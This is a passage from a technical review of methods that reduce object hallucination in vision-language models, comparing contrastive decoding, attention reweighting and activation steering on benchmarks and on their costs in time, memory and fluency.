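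DMAS produced a much larger gain on MMVP, a test built from pairs of visibly different images that CLIP encodes similarly. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 30.3 to 54.3, but Qwen-VL's rose only from 41.0 to 43.3. The LLaVA-1.5 gain is surprising because steering the language model can't restore details that CLIP failed to encode. DMAS also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 43.4% to 56.0% on ViQuAE, which tests knowledge about people, places and other named subjects. Better use of the image would not supply those facts. DMAS learned from pairs of right and wrong answers, so it may have improved how the model answers questions in general.

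On IllusionVQA, a test of optical illusions, the gains were small, from 32.6 to 35.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.7 to 33.6 for Qwen-VL.

### Stories and other requests to imagine

In *VOPE*, Long, Shan and colleagues (2025) don't count every absent object as a hallucination, because an object that isn't in the picture is an error in a caption but may belong in a story. They had each model caption photographs, reason about what might have happened, or write a story, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was in the picture. Hal-D is the share that were absent among the objects the model said were present, and Hal-I is the share that were present among those it said were absent.

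They tested several methods on LLaVA-1.5. The last two columns of this table, for stories, follow from their figures.

| Method | Hal-D | Hal-I | Absent objects per 100 mentioned | Absent objects the model said were present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.6% | 13.6% | 25 | 72% |
| VCD | 17.7% | 19.1% | 25 | 63% |
| VTI | 12.1% | 25.5% | 16 | 70% |

Long and colleagues conclude that the methods don't address hallucination in imaginative tasks, because Hal-I stayed level or rose. But Hal-I can mislead. It rose under VTI partly because the stories contained fewer imagined objects that the model correctly recognised as imagined, which shrinks the total on which Hal-I is based.

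The last column supports their conclusion better. Under greedy decoding, the model wrongly classified 72% of the absent objects in its stories as present in the picture, and VTI hardly changed that share. VTI mostly stopped the model from mentioning absent objects, which is useful in a caption but makes a story less inventive. With VCD, the model correctly classified somewhat more of the absent objects, but it also wrongly classified 2.9% of the objects in the picture as absent, compared with 1.5% without VCD.

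Newer models make different mistakes on this test. By the same arithmetic, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, without any intervention, wrongly affirmed only about a fifth of the absent objects in their stories, but they denied 14% and 16% of the objects that were in the picture. A method that makes a model more reluctant to affirm objects might therefore help LLaVA-1.5 but harm these models.

### False premises and long reasoning

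Newer models often reason at length before answering, which gives an early mistake more chances to spread. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PVFH-Bench* by asking models about absent objects that resemble something in the picture. In one example, the photograph shows a newspaper, and the model is asked whether "the magazine" is in the upper or lower half. The correct answer is that there is no magazine.

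Across ten models without explicit reasoning, accuracy averaged 76.0% when the question asked whether an absent object was present, but 45.2% when the question assumed that it was. For the five models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered accuracy on questions that assumed the object was present from 60.9% to 40.2%. Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. But reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on the questions that only asked whether the object was present, from 74.0% to 83.0%.

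In more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors on false-premise questions, the model had correctly answered that the object was absent when asked directly. Mistaking another object for the absent one therefore can't explain most of these errors. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that there was no license plate in the picture, concluded that it had to answer anyway, and gave the position of a sign.

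Wang and colleagues tested no interventions, but their attention measurements suggest a problem for attention reweighting. In 50 matched pairs of questions, the false premise increased attention to the similar-looking real object by 17.4% per token while the model wrote its answer. If a question asks about a magazine when the image shows a newspaper, a method that strengthens the model's existing attention would increase its focus on the newspaper, but the model's error is treating the newspaper as a magazine.

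## What the interventions cost in speed, memory and fluency

Contrastive decoding takes almost twice as long per token as ordinary generation because it runs the model twice. Activation steering adds almost no time, and attention reweighting by itself adds a little. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) hardly makes captions more repetitive, but strong attention reweighting or badly placed steering can make a model repeat one sentence until it reaches the token limit.

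### Where the time goes

A vision-language model first processes the whole prompt, including the image tokens, in a single pass that handles all positions in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. It then runs once for each further token, computing only the newest position. For the earlier positions, as Huang explains, it normally reuses stored keys and values, the vectors that attention works with.

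A yes-or-no answer can be a single token, so reading the prompt takes nearly all the time. For a caption of 100 tokens, the later runs usually take longer than the prompt. Each family adds something different:

- Contrastive decoding reads a second prompt, stores a second set of keys and values, and runs the model a second time for every token.
- Attention reweighting changes scores or weights within the ordinary run, so the software has to give access to them.
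- Activation steering adds one vector in each chosen layer. CAS, the method from the study of visual neglect, steers four layers, which takes 16,384 additions per token. A 7-billion-parameter model performs roughly 14 billion operations per token anyway.

Many methods combine families and have the overhead of both. PAI reweights attention but also subtracts the result of a run without the image. TLVS is a steering method, but it runs the model with and without the image to set its strength. CAAC reran the model for only 14% of tokens, an average of about 1.14 runs per token. RVCD needs an extra run for every picture it retrieves, so a draft caption with two unconfirmed and three confirmed objects would require six runs per token.

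PND, which contrasts amplified and degraded versions of the image, runs the model three times per token. It also uses an external model, BLIP, to extract attention maps, but BLIP processes the image and question only once. For a long caption, the two additional runs per token should therefore add much more overhead than BLIP does. Jiang and colleagues call the overhead modest and attribute it mainly to extracting the attention maps.

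### Measured time per token

Wu, Zhang and Song timed ten set-ups of LLaVA-1.5 on one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. They don't give the batch size or output length for this test, but they report time per token. This is fairer than time per caption, which would make a method look faster just because it produces shorter captions.

| Method | What it adds | Milliseconds per token (± standard deviation) | Relative to no intervention |
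|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.7 ± 2.8 | 1.0 |
| CAS | Vectors in four layers | 28.1 ± 1.1 | 0.95 |
| SSL | Steering with features from a separately trained network | 28.5 ± 1.1 | 0.96 |
| DoLa | A contrast between layers of the same run | 33.7 ± 1.4 | 1.14 |
| AttnReal | Attention moved from earlier text to the image | 35.1 ± 2.6 | 1.18 |
| DeCo | Another contrast between layers | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 1.38 |
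| VCD | A run with a noisy image | 56.0 ± 1.1 | 1.89 |
| PAI | Reweighted attention and a run without the image | 56.4 ± 1.3 | 1.90 |
| CODE | A contrast with the model's own description of the image | 113.1 ± 12.3 | 3.81 |
| OPERA | Several candidate texts, with backtracking | 464.0 ± 385.4 | 15.7 |

At these rates, a 100-token caption takes 3.0 seconds without intervention, 5.6 with VCD and 46 with OPERA. CAS and SSL can't really be faster than the unmodified model, since they add computation to it. Their apparent lead is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation, so differences of a millisecond or two aren't meaningful here.

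PAI takes almost the same time as VCD, so most of its delay probably comes from its second run, which leaves out the image. AttnReal needs no second run, so its time is a better measure of how much reweighting alone slows generation.

Wu, Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on NVIDIA A100 cards. Generation took about 25 milliseconds per token with or without their steering method, Revis, and about 50 with the contrastive methods VCD or M3ID.

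Better software could make contrastive decoding faster for a single user. With one request at a time, a graphics card spends much of each run reading the model's weights from memory. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 GB in 16-bit precision, and an RTX 3090 reads about 936 GB per second, so each run takes at least 15 milliseconds. If the software processed the clear and noisy images together, the card could read the weights once for both. The measured ratio of 1.9 suggests that the tested code ran them one after the other. On a busy server, though, the second run would still use capacity that could have gone to another user's request.

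The same time could also be used to run a larger model. A 13-billion-parameter model has nearly twice as many weights to read as a 7-billion-parameter one, so running it unmodified should take about as long per token as running the smaller model with VCD. In the DMAS experiments described earlier, the unmodified 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 45.0%, compared with 51.0% for the smaller model. VCD showed no clear benefit on LLaVA-1.5's captions. However, the larger model needs about 12 GB more memory for its weights.

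### Memory for a second run

Wu, Zhang and Song did not measure memory, but it is easy to calculate for the stored keys and values. LLaVA-1.5-7B stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers each, in all 32 layers, for every token. In 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes, so one token needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 4096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 524{,}288\ \text{bytes} = 0.5\ \text{MiB}.$$

A second copy of the 576 image tokens takes 288 MiB. Contrastive decoding also needs a second copy of the text tokens that follow the image, because the degraded image changes their hidden states. With 64 text tokens in the prompt and 512 in the answer, the full second copy takes 576 MiB.

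For a single user, that is only about 4% of the memory the weights use. It matters more when a server handles many requests at once. An RTX 3090 has 24 GiB of memory, with about 11 GiB left after loading the weights. That would hold at most 19 such sequences, or nine with contrastive decoding. Many newer models share keys and values between attention heads, which shrinks the store, but they often use more image tokens.

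Some contrastive methods do less computation in the second run. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) introduced SID, which keeps only a few image tokens in that run. According to *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025), this significantly reduces the overhead of contrastive decoding. If SID kept 58 of the 576 image tokens in every layer, the image tokens' keys and values would take 29 MiB instead of 288 MiB. With 64 text tokens, the second prompt would also be about a fifth as long.

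The time per token would improve much less for a single user, because the second run would still have to read 14 GB of weights, and leaving out most of the image tokens would save it from reading only about 0.3 GB of keys and values. The saving grows when a server processes many requests at once, because they share the weights but each has its own keys and values.

Chen, Liu and Qiu describe the overhead of their object-aligned contrast as a single cacheable forward pass through DINO, the network that chooses which parts of the image to mask. Ten questions about one photograph therefore need only one mask. But the language model still has to run on the masked image for every token of every answer, so the method should take about as long per token as VCD.

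If the image comes before the question, the software can also reuse the image's keys and values for all ten questions, since earlier positions can't attend to later ones. ICD could save more in LLaVA because it changes only the instruction, so both runs can share one copy of the image's keys and values if the instruction comes after the image. This wouldn't work in InstructBLIP, where the instruction affects the image tokens.

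### Losing fast attention

Attention reweighting can prevent a model from using fused attention programs such as FlashAttention. These programs compute attention weights in small blocks and discard each block after using it, so they never store the full table of weights in memory. A method that reads or edits the weights may have to switch to a slower program that builds the full table.

For a 640-token prompt, the attention table for one head has 640 × 640 entries. The tables for all 32 heads in one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B take up 25 MiB in 16-bit precision, which is manageable. But their size grows with the square of the prompt's length, reaching 1 GiB per layer at 4,096 tokens.

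PAI can avoid most of this overhead because it changes only the scores from the newest position, which form a single row of the table. The software could process the prompt with the fused program and switch to the slower one afterwards. AttnReal's 18% delay may partly come from losing fused attention, but the timing test doesn't separate this from the effect of the reweighting itself.

VAALE needs more of the table because it uses the scores between image tokens and prompt tokens. Wang, Li and Liu compute the resulting matrices before generation, store them and load them for each new token. If VAALE keeps a 576 × 576 matrix for every head in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5, the matrices take about 284 MiB, almost as much as the image's keys and values. VAALE also follows five candidate texts at once and writes a description of the image before it answers, which delays even one-word answers.

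### Repetition and broken text

Wu, Zhang and Song measured repetition by listing every sequence of six consecutive tokens in a caption and calculating

$$\text{repetition} = 1000 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{distinct sequences}}{\text{all sequences}}\right).$$

A score of 0 means that no sequence occurs twice. They also measured vocabulary diversity, the average share of distinct words in a 50-token window. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 photographs, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens.

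| Method | CHAIR-S | Repetition | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 1.7 | 0.703 |
| VCD | 57.6% | 2.0 | 0.713 |
| AttnReal | 45.4% | 8.4 | 0.658 |
| PAI | 37.4% | 27.2 | 0.631 |
| SSL | 44.8% | 7.6 | 0.693 |
| CAS | 35.8% | 0.8 | 0.703 |

VCD barely changed repetition, but it also did not reduce CHAIR-S. PAI reduced CHAIR-S by 20 points but made repetition 16 times as common. A repetition score of 27.2 means that only 2.7% of the sequences were repeats, but the score would be about the same if one caption in 37 consisted almost entirely of repeats and the rest had none.

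One of PAI's captions described a pair of scissors, then got stuck repeating that they were on a table and that the handle was visible. Such loops also waste time, because a caption that runs to the 512-token limit takes 29 seconds at PAI's speed, compared with about six for a 100-token caption.

Repetition can also make CHAIR-I look better, because the metric counts every mention of an object. If a caption mentions four real objects and one absent one, its CHAIR-I is 20%. If the model then mentions one of the real objects 15 more times, CHAIR-I falls to 5%. CHAIR-S doesn't change, because the caption still contains an absent object.

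Stronger steering can increase repetition as it reduces hallucination. When Wu, Zhang and Song used only the vector that contrasts the image with stored knowledge, a strength of −1 raised LLaVA-1.5's repetition from 1.7 to 2.2. A strength of −2 lowered CHAIR-S to 35.4% but raised repetition to 5.3.

Reducing hallucination doesn't always increase repetition. With the vector that contrasts the image with text, a strength of +1 lowered both CHAIR-S, to 36.6%, and repetition, to 1.0. On Qwen-VL, however, the full CAS method raised repetition from 0.6 to 1.4. The paper doesn't flag this increase because it highlights repetition scores in red only when they are at least three times the baseline.

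The choice of layer matters even more. At strengths that worked in layers 11 to 14 of LLaVA-1.5, steering layers 1 to 4 raised the share of six-token sequences that were repeats from about 0.17% to 98% or more. Steering layers 6 to 9 raised it to about 47%. From layer 16 onwards, steering hardly changed the captions' CHAIR scores. Early changes may do more damage because they pass through many more layers.

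A repetition score doesn't catch every kind of broken text. Wu, Zhang and Song labelled Qwen-VL's output degenerate at a score of 10.6, but not InstructBLIP's at 12.6. Text can also fail by being empty or nonsensical. When the raw visual vector in the Revis experiments made the model repeat itself endlessly or produce nothing, both CHAIR scores fell to zero.

Perplexity, another common measure of fluency, shows how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Huang cites a text-only example in which steering the attention heads of LLaMA-7B, a language model, raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. Steering also raised the model's cross-entropy on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, so it rose by about 28%, from 8.7 to 11.1.

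Perplexity would be less useful for judging the captions themselves. Once a model has repeated a sentence several times, it assigns the next repetition a high probability, so a caption stuck in a loop can get an excellent score. A fluency test therefore needs to also measure repetition, and preferably include human ratings.

Ratings by language models give only indirect evidence of fluency. On the MM-Vet questions that test text generation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.0 without intervention, 60.1 with VCD, 61.4 with Revis and 37.8 with VTI. These scores mainly reflect correctness, so they don't separate clumsy writing from wrong content, but VTI's drop is too large to ignore. Revis also lowered LLaVA-1.5's overall MM-Vet score from 35.9 to 33.5. GPT-4.1 rated output produced with PND higher for relevance, accuracy, common sense and precision, but none of these ratings measures fluency directly.

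### Preparation and access

VCD and PAI need no example data to build their interventions, but someone still has to choose the strength. Steering methods usually need both a chosen strength and examples. CAS uses 161 examples, and computing its vectors takes a few minutes on one RTX 3090. Making the examples was more work. Wu, Zhang and Song had a language model draft the questions, then checked them by hand. For the 51 pictures that contradict common sense, they used a commercial image generator, because smaller generators tended to turn a blue banana back to yellow.

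Finding good settings can take much longer than computing the vectors. Captioning 500 photographs at 100 tokens each takes about 23 minutes at CAS's speed, so testing every combination of five strengths for each of two vectors would take almost ten hours. CAS also needs a separate set of captions to find where in the text each model tends to hallucinate. Huang makes the general point that a vector may take little computation to apply but require a computationally heavy search over layers and strengths first.

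Revis reduces this search by choosing the layer automatically, and it needs only 200 images to prepare. The strength and the threshold for intervening still depend on the model. A poor choice of layer can make the model perform worse. Steering Qwen2.5-VL-7B four layers too early raised CHAIR-S from 31% to 37% and lowered MM-Vet from 70.2 to 60.4. Steering LLaVA-1.5 three layers too early caused endless repetition.

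All three families also need more access than a service that returns only finished text provides. Contrastive decoding needs the logits of every plausible token from both runs to choose the next one. Some commercial services return probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which might be enough for a yes-or-no question. But a caption could require comparing a token that is on the list in one run and missing from it in the other.

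Attention reweighting and activation steering change a model's internal values while it runs. Outside researchers can't do this to closed models, so nearly all the evidence comes from models with public weights, such as LLaVA and Qwen.

Even with public weights, fast serving software may not support such changes. Nullu avoids this problem by editing the weights once, so the model runs in ordinary software, including fused attention. Researchers could also build a fixed steering vector into a layer, but it would then affect every position in the prompt. CAS steers only the prompt's last position and the tokens that follow, so researchers would have to test a built-in version separately.
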